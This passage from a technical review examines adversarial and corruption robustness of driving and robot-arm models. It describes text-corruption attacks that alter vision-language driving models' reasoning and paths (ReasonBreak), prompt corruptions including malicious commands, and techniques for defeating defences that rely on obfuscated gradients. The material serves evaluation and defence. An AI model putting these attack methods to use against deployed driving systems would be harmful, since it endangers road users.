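An encoder defence cannot help when the instruction is corrupted. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes robot-arm models on corrupted text and images. In the first stage, the model trains on increasingly corrupted instructions, then on increasingly corrupted images. In the second stage, it trains only on clean data. Both stages use the same loss, which compares the model's actions with a recorded demonstration. The method does not search for worst-case corruptions, so it is perturbation-based fine-tuning rather than adversarial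 training.

The table shows how often OpenVLA completed its task under corruptions it had trained on and under new types, in per cent.

| Training | Text: trained types | Text: new types | Images: trained types | Images: new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robust training | 47.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| Clean and corrupted data mixed | 65.6 | 52.7 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| First stage only | 60.3 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 64.8 |
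| Both stages | 68.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 68.6 |

The gains were almost entirely in handling text. Against new image corruptions, the success rate barely changed, rising from 68.56 to 68.63 per cent. This is consistent with findings in image classifiers, where robustness to one type of corruption transfers unevenly to others. The lack of improvement on images matters because a car depends far more on its cameras than on written instructions.

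Separating the stages also helped less than the overall gains suggest, because mixing the data gave most of the benefit for text and nearly all of it for familiar image corruptions. Xie and colleagues justify the separation by saying that clean and corrupted inputs pull the model in conflicting directions. They measured this on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and the original model scored 0.09 for corrupted text and 0.51 for corrupted images. Neither score is negative, so on average the two aims seem nearly unrelated for text and partly shared for images.

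The strength of the training corruptions matters too. Under Gaussian noise, OpenVLA succeeded in 1.0 per cent of attempts after STRONG-VLA training and in 60.9 per cent after training with RobustVLA, an earlier method that uses stronger noise. When the colours were changed instead, it succeeded in 69.3 per cent of attempts after STRONG-VLA training and 38.1 per cent after RobustVLA.

The tests on a real robot arm were small. With gibberish added to the instruction, the arm put a carrot into a bowl in none of 10 attempts before training and in all 10 after. But it put a cube on a plate in only 2 of 10 attempts after training, up from 1, and on clean inputs its successes at that task fell from 8 to 6.

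### A defence built for driving

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes the fourth route and leaves the driving model's weights unchanged. A detector first tries to reconstruct each image block by block, and large reconstruction errors suggest an attack. If the errors cluster in one place, the detector classifies the attack as a patch and covers it in grey. If they are spread out, it classifies the attack as noise across the whole image and passes the case to a prompt-correction step.

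For that step, a frozen copy of CLIP compares the image with the prompt. If they match poorly, three gradient steps adjust the prompt's features to fit the image better, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The system then finds the words in the driving model's vocabulary nearest to the adjusted features and adds them to the prompt. In the published example, these include fragments such as "thisvideo" and a row of exclamation marks. They may still steer the model's attention, but a safety engineer would struggle to check what they mean. The attacked image also guides the correction, so an attack that fools CLIP could make the prompt worse.

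Peng and colleagues tested robust fine-tuning mainly on Dolphins, a model that answers questions about driving videos. Fine-tuning raised the overall score by an average of 1.06 points in the test with noise attacks, and raised a different score by 3.83 in the test with patch attacks on traffic signs. The headline improvement of 4.89 per cent appears to be the sum of these two gains, although the tests used different measures. The averages also include clean videos. In the noise test, the score rose by 1.80 points on clean videos but only 0.88 under the strongest attack. Under that attack, answers about weather and time of day improved, but the score for traffic lights fell from 59.0 to 54.8.

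The system also ran at 0.44 frames per second, or more than two seconds per frame. Almost all of this delay comes from the driving model, which ran at 0.46 frames per second without prompt correction. The questions cover weather, lights, objects and signs, and *NutVLM* was not tested on planning or closed-loop driving.

### When the explanation changes

Whether these defences would improve reasoning depends partly on how reasoning fails. Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes under eight disturbances involving artificial noise, fog, darkness or brightness. The model produces a short explanation and a path of 64 positions covering 6.4 seconds. The researchers compared each result with the same model's output for the clean scene.

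In one case, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to staying in the lane because no road user needed attention. The model had lost track of the vehicle, but the new explanation was worded as confidently as the old one, so a reader could not tell from the text that the image was poor.

The path moved by 4.1 metres on average when the explanation stayed the same, and by 21.8 metres when it changed. By the definition given, each figure is a norm over the whole path, the square root of the summed squared shifts at all 64 positions. Dividing by the square root of 64 gives a typical shift of about 0.5 and 2.7 metres per position. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a shift above 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes, but 5 metres on this measure is only about 0.6 metres per position.

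The difference is still large, and it appeared under every type of disturbance. But a severe disturbance could change both the explanation and the path without the explanation influencing the path. Sampling may also contribute. The model samples its words using a fixed random seed, so if it then samples the path too, a change in the explanation's length would change which random numbers are used for the path.

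A changed path is not always worse, either. Even the heaviest noise raised the average error against the human driver's path only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. In darkness, 39 per cent of explanations changed, but the error rose by 0.05 metres, which could be due to chance.

Suppressing the model's explanation raised the path error by about 0.28 metres on average, in both clean and disturbed scenes. This suggests that writing the explanation helps, but the researchers suppressed it by stopping the text after one token, and the model may simply work less well in that unfamiliar mode. They recommend training on heavy noise, low light and scenes with stop signals or a vehicle ahead, but did not test this by fine-tuning the model.

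### Stated reasons and actual paths

Corrupted text gives different results. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) changed capital letters, scrambled words and added character errors in the text given to two Alpamayo models, but left the images unchanged. They found only a weak correlation between changes in reasoning and changes in the path. The path could shift a long way with hardly any change in the stated reason, or stay much the same when the reason changed. ICR-Drive (2026) also studies altered instructions for language-driven cars, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues note that this group of studies does not examine written reasoning together with the path.

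The two findings are compatible. Noise in the camera images can distort information that both the explanation and the path depend on, so they change together. Text is a small part of the input, so corrupting it may alter the wording more than the driving. Neither finding shows that the written reason controls the path. Fine-tuning a model to give stable explanations could therefore leave its driving almost as fragile as before.

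*ReasonBreak* also compares Alpamayo 1, trained on examples, with Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained further with reinforcement learning. In the recorded scenes, an attack could try many corruptions and counted as successful if any one worked. In simulation, the text received one random corruption at each step.

| Share of successful attacks | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes: overall reasoning changed | 83.6% | 42.2% |
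| Recorded scenes: reasoning missing | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Recorded scenes: path worse | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Simulation: path worse | 72% | 48% |

Alpamayo 1.5 kept its reasoning and path more stable than Alpamayo 1 did, but it more often produced no reasoning at all. Teymoorianfard and colleagues also conclude that successful attacks on its reasoning harmed its safety more. For example, when attacks changed the object named in the reasoning, its collision rate rose by 1.4 percentage points to 6.1 per cent, while Alpamayo 1's fell slightly to 8.5 per cent. The test used 195 recorded scenes, so a rise of 1.4 points among the successful attacks is roughly one extra collision. Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation commands, which Alpamayo 1 does not, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

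The proposed defence uses fixed rules to clean the text before the model receives it. Without any fine-tuning, this cut the success rate of attacks on overall reasoning from 83.6 to 42.8 per cent. That is still surprisingly high for text that should be almost back to normal. Some errors probably survived the cleaning, but a model that samples its words may also change its answer by chance over several attempts. Repeated runs on the original text would show how often the answer changes without an attack.

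### Does the model use the image?

A model that makes little use of its camera images will be little affected by fog. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared language-based driving models with UniAD and VAD on recorded scenes. It tested six sensor corruptions, including fog, rain and darkness, and five prompt corruptions, such as missing words, distracting conversation and malicious commands. The language-based models were more robust to most of the sensor corruptions but clearly vulnerable to corrupted prompts.

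The first result could reflect their broad training on images and text, or it could come from other inputs. The version of DriveVLM in this comparison receives the car's path over the previous two seconds, which is often enough to guess its path over the next few seconds on a straight road.

The benchmark's main measure makes this hard to judge:

MCL2 = (path error with corruption / path error without it) × (1 + share of invalid outputs)

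An output is invalid if no usable path can be read from it. Suppose one model has an error of 0.5 metres in clear weather and 1.5 metres in fog, while another has an error of 1.5 metres in both. With no invalid outputs, the first scores 3 and the second scores 1, so the second appears perfectly robust even though it is no better in fog and far worse in clear weather. The penalty for invalid outputs is also mild, because a model that fails to give a path in one case out of ten scores only 10 per cent worse.

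Liao and colleagues also adapt their own model to corrupted data without labels. The model produces separate paths from the cameras, from LiDAR and from all sensors combined, then trains on the path to which it assigns the highest probability. This could help when fog spoils the camera images but leaves the LiDAR usable. But if the model assigns the highest probability to a wrong path, the adaptation would reinforce the error.

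There are similar doubts about the other driving results. In the *NutVLM* tests, Dolphins scored higher under two of the attacks (46.4 and 47.4) than on clean videos (45.0). Those attacks may have been weak, or the scoring, which partly counts matching words, may have missed real errors. Many answers may also depend more on the question than on the video. Alpamayo R1 receives the car's recent motion, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that this may keep its path steady in the dark while its explanation changes. On clean images, its path error was less than a third of the error from a forecast that assumes constant speed and direction, but such a forecast never turns or brakes. A fairer comparison would give the same model blank images or images from another scene. If its path error hardly changed, its robustness to fog would mean very little.

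The risk also depends on which part of the model a developer fine-tunes. Training an encoder to reproduce the original features penalises it for ignoring the image. Training the whole model to copy recorded paths when given badly corrupted images may teach it to rely on the car's past motion, because that input stays reliable.

### Reasoning about other road users

None of these seven studies measures whether robust fine-tuning improves a model's reasoning about other road users, although other work may have. The three that fine-tuned models adversarially or on a planned series of corruptions used robot arms or general images, and *NutVLM* includes questions about the scene but not about what another driver will do. *ReasonBreak* comes closest because it separates each explanation into the object, its relation to the car, the risk it implies and the planned action. But it scores how far these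 differ from the model's own earlier answer, which may have been wrong.

A test could show the model a van slowing to open a gap, in both clear and foggy images, before and after fine-tuning. It would check whether the model predicts that the van will let the car in and whether the planned path uses the gap. If the fine-tuned model improved only in fog, the training had probably restored its ability to detect the van. If it also improved in clear images, that would be better evidence that it had learned something about the van's driver.

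## How is a claim of robustness checked, and what does robustness cost?

A model's score under attack overstates its robustness if the attack misses a perturbation that would have worked. This may have happened in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where VAD, after MA2T training, planned better paths under attack than on clean images.

### How an attack can fail

A search for an adversarial image may stop too soon. For example, five steps of 1/255 from the original image can change each pixel value by at most 5/255, even when the budget allows 8/255. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that attacks on networks that label every pixel need many steps. With enough steps, they found that several networks previously reported as robust had no robustness at all.

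An attack's step size also affects how robust a network appears. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks at 8/255 on networks trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes. One network came from DDC-AT, an earlier adversarial training method. Its overlap score, averaged over images, was 49.6 per cent without an attack. An attack with up to 200 very small steps lowered it only to 45.3, and the same attack with steps three times as large lowered it to 20.8. With the most damaging of the ten attacks chosen for each image, the score was 0.02.

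A poorly chosen attack objective can also make a network look more robust than it is. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) explain in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that the usual loss keeps growing as a network becomes more certain of a wrong label. Pixels that are already wrong then dominate the gradient, and the attack neglects those that are still right. They built three attacks that avoid this problem and took the worst result. With perturbations of up to 12/255, one of their networks labelled 56.6 per cent of pixels correctly under an older attack but 28.1 per cent under the new set.

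Misleading gradients are harder to notice. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels, 17 units apart on the scale from 0 to 255. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But the network is hardly any safer. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 8 units in the harmful direction, about 8 in 17 cross into the next level and jump by 17 units, so the average shift after rounding is still about 8. The attacker can find the harmful direction by applying the rounding as usual but computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent.

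Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) generalised this method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on such gradients, and it kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

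If a defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. This works against defences such as randomly rotating the LiDAR scan. A network can also have misleading gradients by accident, as voxel-based LiDAR detectors do.

Designers often try to attack their own defences, but this is difficult to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated. Some driving studies, such as those of OpenPilot and the camouflaged car, used much easier tests and seem to have reused attacks prepared before the retraining.

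### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is not working properly:

- A one-step attack does more damage than one with many steps, probably because the longer search has become stuck.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information. The LiDAR detector SECOND showed this pattern.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations that the gradient search has missed. The stop-sign detector's weakness to random noise may be a case of this.
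- A much larger budget does not cause more errors.
- An attack with no limit on its budget fails on some images, although it should always succeed.

A sixth sign that a robustness test is unreliable is that a network scores higher under attack than without one. In the Cityscapes tests, one adversarially trained network scored 33.4 per cent on clean images and 33.5 per cent under the attack with small steps. Other attacks reduced its score to about 17 per cent.

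The absence of these five signs is only weak evidence that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers who treat the signs as a sufficient test, because some defences with misleading gradients show none of them.

### Comparing budgets

Some papers give the budget as a fraction of 255 and others as a decimal. A budget of 8/255 is about 0.031 of the pixel range, whereas 0.2 of the range is 51/255, more than six times as much. The decimal can be ambiguous because many programs rescale pixels before the network receives them, often dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. In those units, 0.2 is about 0.045 of the range, or 11.5/255.

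These differences can matter more than the choice of defence. Among the networks that Croce and colleagues trained, one labelled 88.6 per cent of pixels correctly at 4/255, 71.7 per cent at 8/255 and 28.1 per cent at 12/255. A weak defence tested at 4/255 could therefore appear better than a strong one tested at 12/255.

Budgets that use different norms need converting too. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over them, changes each by 0.5/√3072, about 0.009 or 2.3/255. An attack with this budget can concentrate its changes on a few pixels, but if it changes every pixel equally, it is much weaker than one at 8/255.

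### What a dozen drives can show

Measurements on the road have a different weakness, which is that there are so few of them. The fine-tuned camera model in the street study completed all 12 of its drives in bad conditions. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 12 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹². This chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

so the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 22 per cent. Each separate condition, such as glare, had only three drives, which gives an upper limit of 63 per cent. By distance, 5.4 kilometres without a failure are compatible with one failure every 1.8 kilometres. To bring the limit below 1 per cent per drive, the car would have to complete 299 drives without a failure, or about 135 kilometres on that street. Even this assumes that the drives are independent, whereas repeated drives along one street share the same bends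 and walls.

Showing that one model is better than another takes much less data. The original model completed one of its 12 drives. If both models were equally reliable, the chance of the fine-tuned model doing this much better would be about 1 in 208,000.

Simulated drives cost less than real ones, but researchers don't always repeat them. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested TransFuser and InterFuser on a single 1.1-kilometre route. InterFuser scored 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but 100 in three of nine tests with simulated electromagnetic interference. The interference probably didn't improve its driving. Many scores are exact products of the penalties for individual collisions, which suggests one drive per setting, so chance could explain much of the difference. The comparison of offline error with failures in the real car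 has the same limitation.

### Does robustness have to lower clean performance?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states informally that, for some kinds of data, every robust classifier must have lower clean accuracy, and attributes this to the many weak clues that an accurate classifier can combine. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose half of all images contain a pedestrian. A detector has one strong clue, which is right in 90 per cent of images and which no permitted perturbation can change. It also has 10,000 faint clues, each averaging +0.03 when there is a pedestrian and −0.03 when there isn't, and varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single faint clue is right in only 51 per cent of images, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of just 0.01 and is right in 99.9 per cent.

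An attacker allowed to shift each faint clue by 0.06 can change them all from +0.03 to −0.03. The faint clues then look the same as they would on an empty road, so a robust detector has to ignore them, which limits its accuracy to 90 per cent.

A compromise would not work well either. The strong clue is misleading in a tenth of clean images, so a detector that is right on 99 per cent of clean images must be right on at least nine-tenths of those with a misleading strong clue. To do this, it relies on the faint clues over the strong one. Under attack the faint clues mislead, so the detector is wrong on at least nine-tenths of the images with a correct strong clue, and its overall accuracy is at most 9 per cent.

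The example proves that the conflict can be unavoidable, but it does not show how closely real camera images resemble its data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises several ways researchers have found to reduce the conflict. One method, TRADES, keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty for how far an attack can change the model's output, with a weight that sets the balance between the two. Other methods add unlabelled images to the training data, which may help a model find more clues that survive an attack. In the example, a second strong clue could raise the 90 per cent figure.

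The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes relaxing the goal to probabilistic robustness, which requires the model to be right for most perturbations within the budget instead of all. Random shifts of up to 0.06 would almost cancel out over 10,000 faint clues, so the detector could keep using those clues and stay 99.9 per cent accurate. The method also takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. It suits accidental disturbances better than deliberate ones, because an attacker will look for the few perturbations that still fool the model.

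### How large the cost is now

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much accuracy 186 robust image classifiers, the newest from 2024, lose relative to ordinary ones. The largest average losses, 7.7 to 29.5 points, are relative to the best ordinary classifier of any design, so they partly reflect better architectures and more data. The last column below includes only classifiers that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary version of exactly the same architecture.

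| Images and budget | Robust classifiers | Average accuracy under attack | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 7.9 points (41 classifiers) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 4.0 points (9 classifiers) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 14.0 points (10 classifiers) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 points (all 30) |

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy is still substantial, but it has shrunk. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison correctly classifies 93.6 per cent of clean images and 75.3 per cent of attacked ones. The 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues managed 87.3 and 45.8 per cent, even against a weaker attack. Better methods, larger networks and additional data have improved both figures, so the 2017 results were not the limit.

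Results on street scenes are less encouraging. On Cityscapes, Halmosi and colleagues found that training entirely on attacked images lowered one network's clean pixel accuracy from 93.1 to 83.3 per cent and its overlap score, averaged over classes, from 66.3 to 31.2, but the network labelled 69.8 per cent of pixels correctly under attack. Networks trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images lost little clean accuracy, but they labelled almost no pixels correctly under attack. A small loss of clean accuracy can therefore mean that the training added very little robustness. This is a concern for driving defences that use even fewer attacked images, such as the one in the BEVDet experiment, where attacked images made up 10 per cent of the training data.

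The networks by Croce and colleagues seem to avoid the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. On everyday photographs, one of them classified 92.7 per cent of pixels correctly without an attack and 71.7 per cent under attack. An ordinarily trained network classified 93.4 per cent correctly without an attack. But when Halmosi and colleagues attacked a network from Croce's group, its overlap score was 32.8 per cent when they pooled the pixels of each class over all images, and only 13.2 per cent when they scored each image separately. They think the network is more robust on large objects at the expense of small ones, which pooled scores tend to hide. If the same happens in street scenes, distant pedestrians would be among the first objects the network missed.

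### Computing cost, and when fine-tuning saves money

Adversarial training with K-step PGD needs K passes through the network to find the perturbation and one more to update the parameters. Each pass computes the output and then the gradient. Training with seven steps therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training for the same number of epochs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a robust model may also have to be much larger, which adds more computation.

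Croce and colleagues reduced the training computation by starting from an image classifier that was already robust. The table shows results for one network on everyday photographs. Its cost column gives computation relative to 50 epochs of ordinary training, calculated from the number of steps and epochs.

| Starting point | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
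|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 2 | 50 | 3× | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Robust classifier | 2 | 50 | 3× | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary classifier | 2 | 300 | 18× | 93.1% | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Ordinary classifier | 5 | 50 | 6× | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Robust classifier | 5 | 50 | 6× | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary classifier | 5 | 300 | 36× | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% |

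From a robust starting point, 50 epochs of training achieved about as much as 300 epochs from an ordinary one, with a sixth of the computation. From an ordinary starting point, 50 epochs with two attack steps produced almost no robustness, although the network had trained on attacked images throughout.

Fine-tuning an existing model for a few epochs takes less computation than retraining it. With seven attack steps, three epochs of fine-tuning take as much computation as 24 ordinary epochs, while 50 epochs of adversarial training from scratch take as much as 400. Each epoch can still take a long time for a large driving model, and UniAD needed a day for one epoch of MA2T. The first row of the table also shows that a short run from ordinary weights may achieve nothing. The saving is most dependable when robust weights already exist, as they do for many image classifiers, but a LiDAR detector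 or forecasting network cannot reuse those weights.

For fog or a dirty lens, perturbation-based fine-tuning takes far less compute than adversarial training because it doesn't search for a worst-case perturbation at each update. An update needs only one pass, plus the time to generate the degraded image.

### Detecting an attack without retraining

Other methods leave the driving model's weights unchanged and act while the car is driving. Sahu and colleagues trained a small separate network, AD², to detect attacks on the camera images. It uses the current and previous images from three cameras to check whether overlapping views agree and whether the scene has changed plausibly between frames. It labels the current images as normal or as one of three attacks: blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects added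 within a limit on pixel changes.

AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, while CyberDet, an earlier detector, labelled 98.1 per cent correctly. AD² is also smaller (1.1 million parameters against 23.5 million) and faster (0.16 milliseconds per sample against 0.26).

The perfect score covers only the three attacks that AD² was trained on. Training used one simulated route and testing used another, and the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack would require sound or electromagnetic patterns too precise to produce in practice. This is plausible for the sound and electromagnetic attacks but does not apply to the ghost objects, which an attacker adds by editing pixels.

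AD²'s false-alarm rate is also uncertain. AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, which gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.17 per cent on the rate. At the simulated cameras' 20 frames per second, that limit allows a false alarm about every 30 seconds, even if the samples were independent. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could hand control to a backup system that parks the car, but they have not built one. Frequent false alarms would make such a system unusable, and an attacker could trigger it deliberately to stop the car.

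### Enhancing the image while driving

Image enhancement is meant to improve the model's answer rather than warn that it may be wrong. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, October 2026) tested Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), which uses the model's own attention to emphasise the relevant parts of an image and requires no training. The tests covered five models that answered questions about driving scenes, using clean images and images with artificial glare, fog, motion blur or lens obstructions.

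The results depended on the model and the questions. VEA raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on French driving-theory questions by 7.4 points with clean images and by 6.7 to 7.8 points with degraded ones. But accuracy fell by 1.3 to 4.1 points on questions about distances and directions, which often depend on movement. The model had answered only 9.5 per cent of these correctly even with clean images. Mammen and colleagues explain that VEA adds no information about motion.

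A model can become more accurate on degraded images without becoming more robust. Glare lowered Alpamayo's accuracy on questions about nuScenes scenes from 50.0 to 45.1 per cent. With VEA, its accuracy was 58.0 per cent on clean images and 48.3 per cent under glare, so both figures improved but the loss from glare roughly doubled. VEA did reduce the loss for Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model. Glare had lowered that model's accuracy from 42.1 to 29.5 per cent, and VEA recovered 5.4 points while leaving accuracy on clean images almost unchanged.

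On the driving-theory questions, Alpamayo's answers became more accurate, but its confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. A car that slows down when its model's confidence is low would therefore benefit less from the added accuracy.

VEA generally added less than a second per answer, but it added up to 3 seconds for one model on questions about distances and directions. A car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres in 3 seconds, but less than a centimetre in the time AD² takes to check a frame. Mammen and colleagues tested VEA only on question answering, so its effect on steering or braking is unknown.

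## Why do these defences mostly correct perception and not reasoning about traffic?

Image enhancement, adversarial training on pixels and fine-tuning on synthetic weather are all meant to give a driving model the same information from a disturbed image as from a clean one. That is enough only if the model drives well on clean images, and in traffic it may not. UniAD, for example, merged successfully in about 4 per cent of cases with undisturbed images.

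There are four plausible reasons why research has concentrated on perception. A perturbed image can keep its label, whereas a change in another driver's behaviour may call for a different action. Pixel perturbations can be limited by a simple budget and found using gradients, neither of which is readily available for behaviour. Robust training rewards a model for keeping its output the same, but merging and yielding require the output to change with the situation. Recorded datasets contain no road users who respond to what the model does.

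### A vehicle closing from behind

Suppose a car is about to move into the next lane, where another vehicle is closing from behind at 5 m/s. The merge takes 3 seconds, and the gap at the end must be at least 10 metres. The vehicle behind gains 5 × 3 = 15 metres during the merge, so the gap must be at least 25 metres at the start. The car should merge if the gap is 30 metres, which leaves 15, but wait if it is 20 metres, which would leave only 5.

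The two situations produce quite different rear-camera images. With a typical lens, a vehicle 1.8 metres wide might appear 60 pixels wide at 30 metres and 90 pixels wide at 20. In the second image, a strip 15 pixels wide on each side has changed from road to vehicle. If the road has a brightness of 120 and the vehicle a brightness of 40, on a scale from 0 to 255, those pixels change by 80. A budget of 8/255 limits each pixel's change to 8, so the second image lies far outside the set that adversarial training searches around the first.

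Training on the first image therefore teaches the model to merge for any image within 8/255 of it. This helps because faint noise might otherwise make the 30-metre gap look like 20 metres. But it doesn't teach the model what to do when the gap really is 20 metres. The model can learn that only from another example with its own label, as in ordinary training.

A larger budget doesn't solve the problem. At a gap of 25 metres, where the right action changes, a budget of 8/255 lets the vehicle's sides move by a tenth of a pixel, or about 7 centimetres of distance. If these strips are the largest difference between the two images, a budget of 80/255 would include the 20-metre image, and training would wrongly label it "merge".

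So far the driver behind has kept a constant speed. The table shows what happens if the driver reacts to the merge.

| Gap at the start | Driver behind | Average closing speed | Gap needed | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | Keeps the same speed | 5 m/s | 25 m | Merge |
| 20 m | Keeps the same speed | 5 m/s | 25 m | Wait |
| 20 m | Eases off | 1 m/s | 13 m | Merge |
| 30 m | Speeds up | 8 m/s | 34 m | Wait |

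The first and last rows can start with the same image. The right action depends on what the other driver does next, which no pixel perturbation can represent.

### Labels that stay correct

The need for a correct label has also shaped research on forecasting. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied forecasts of an autonomous car's own path in Waymo recordings. Five people marked every road user in each scene who might influence the car. The researchers then deleted the road users whom none of the five had marked, on average 87 per cent of the total. They chose this perturbation because it should leave the correct path unchanged.

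The deletions changed the forecast error by 25 to 38 per cent on average, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. Training on similar deletions helped a little. When MultiPath++, one of the networks, was trained on scenes with stationary road users randomly removed, the average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and the error on complete scenes fell from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. In a separate experiment that used the human annotations, the average change fell from 0.150 to 0.138 metres.

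Roelofs and colleagues also deleted the road users who did matter, but only to check that the forecasts responded. They could not train on these scenes in the same way, because nobody knows what path the car would have taken without, say, the cyclist ahead. The forecast moved closer to the recorded path in 43 per cent of these scenes, but this is hard to interpret because the recorded path may no longer be correct.

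Even deletions that seem harmless can change the right answer. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) simulated crowds and removed people who individually had no influence on the pedestrian being studied. When they removed more than two of these people at once, that pedestrian often took a different path. Some of the changes that Roelofs and colleagues counted as errors may therefore have been reasonable responses to an emptier scene.

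Labels are a practical obstacle, but methods that train planners against difficult driving get around it by using rewards or computed escape paths instead of the recorded action. In the merging example, simple arithmetic gives the right answer for any gap. Real traffic has no such formula, so each new situation needs a simulator, an expert or a carefully designed reward to supply the answer. A perturbed image needs none of these because it can reuse the original image's label.

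### Choosing a budget for behaviour

A limit in metres doesn't work for behaviour the way 8/255 works for pixels. Reducing the gap from 30 to 20 metres reverses which action is right, but reducing it from 60 to 50 metres does not. A limit small enough to keep the right action the same in every situation would hardly change the traffic.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding an ideal measure of distance between inputs is as hard as solving the original task. An ideal measure would always place inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different answers, so anyone could classify a new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. In traffic, a perfect perturbation budget for behaviour would therefore already have to encode when a car should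 merge.

The proof also applies to images, so no pixel budget is perfect either. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch. This change has the same ℓ2 norm as random noise that a person can't see. Pixel budgets are convenient because changes within a very small budget rarely alter what an image shows, but a budget doesn't measure whether the content has changed.

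The lack of a ready-made budget makes behaviour harder to study but does not prevent adversarial training on it, because an imperfect budget can still be useful. CAT, for example, weighs each possible attack by the probability that a forecasting network assigns to it.

### Models that become too insensitive

A model can fail by reacting to irrelevant changes in its input or by missing relevant ones. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that ordinary networks missed relevant changes across several tasks and designs in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust training could make this failure worse.

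Tramèr and colleagues measured this with handwritten digits. They changed images until people read a different digit, in one case turning a 3 into a 5 by altering only 20 pixels. A good classifier should change its answer too. The table shows how often two classifiers gave the same new answer as people. The limits in the table are fractions of the full brightness range.

| Change to the image | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (PGD, budget 0.3) |
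|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 56% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% |

The adversarially trained classifier did worse on all three kinds of change, though the samples were small. Another classifier was mathematically proven to be at least 87 per cent accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with people only 12 per cent of the time on 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand within this limit. The proof was valid, but it assumed that an image's original label stayed correct after the change.

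Driving studies use budgets much smaller than 0.3 of the range, which is about 77/255. But on digits the insensitivity extended beyond the training budget. Classifiers trained with a budget of 0.2 were worse than undefended ones at detecting changes of 0.3 or more, and even budgets below 0.1 had some effect. A driving model trained at 8/255 could therefore become less sensitive to the difference between a 30-metre and a 20-metre gap, even though that difference exceeds its budget. Digits are far simpler than road scenes, so this is a possibility to test rather than a known fault of driving models.

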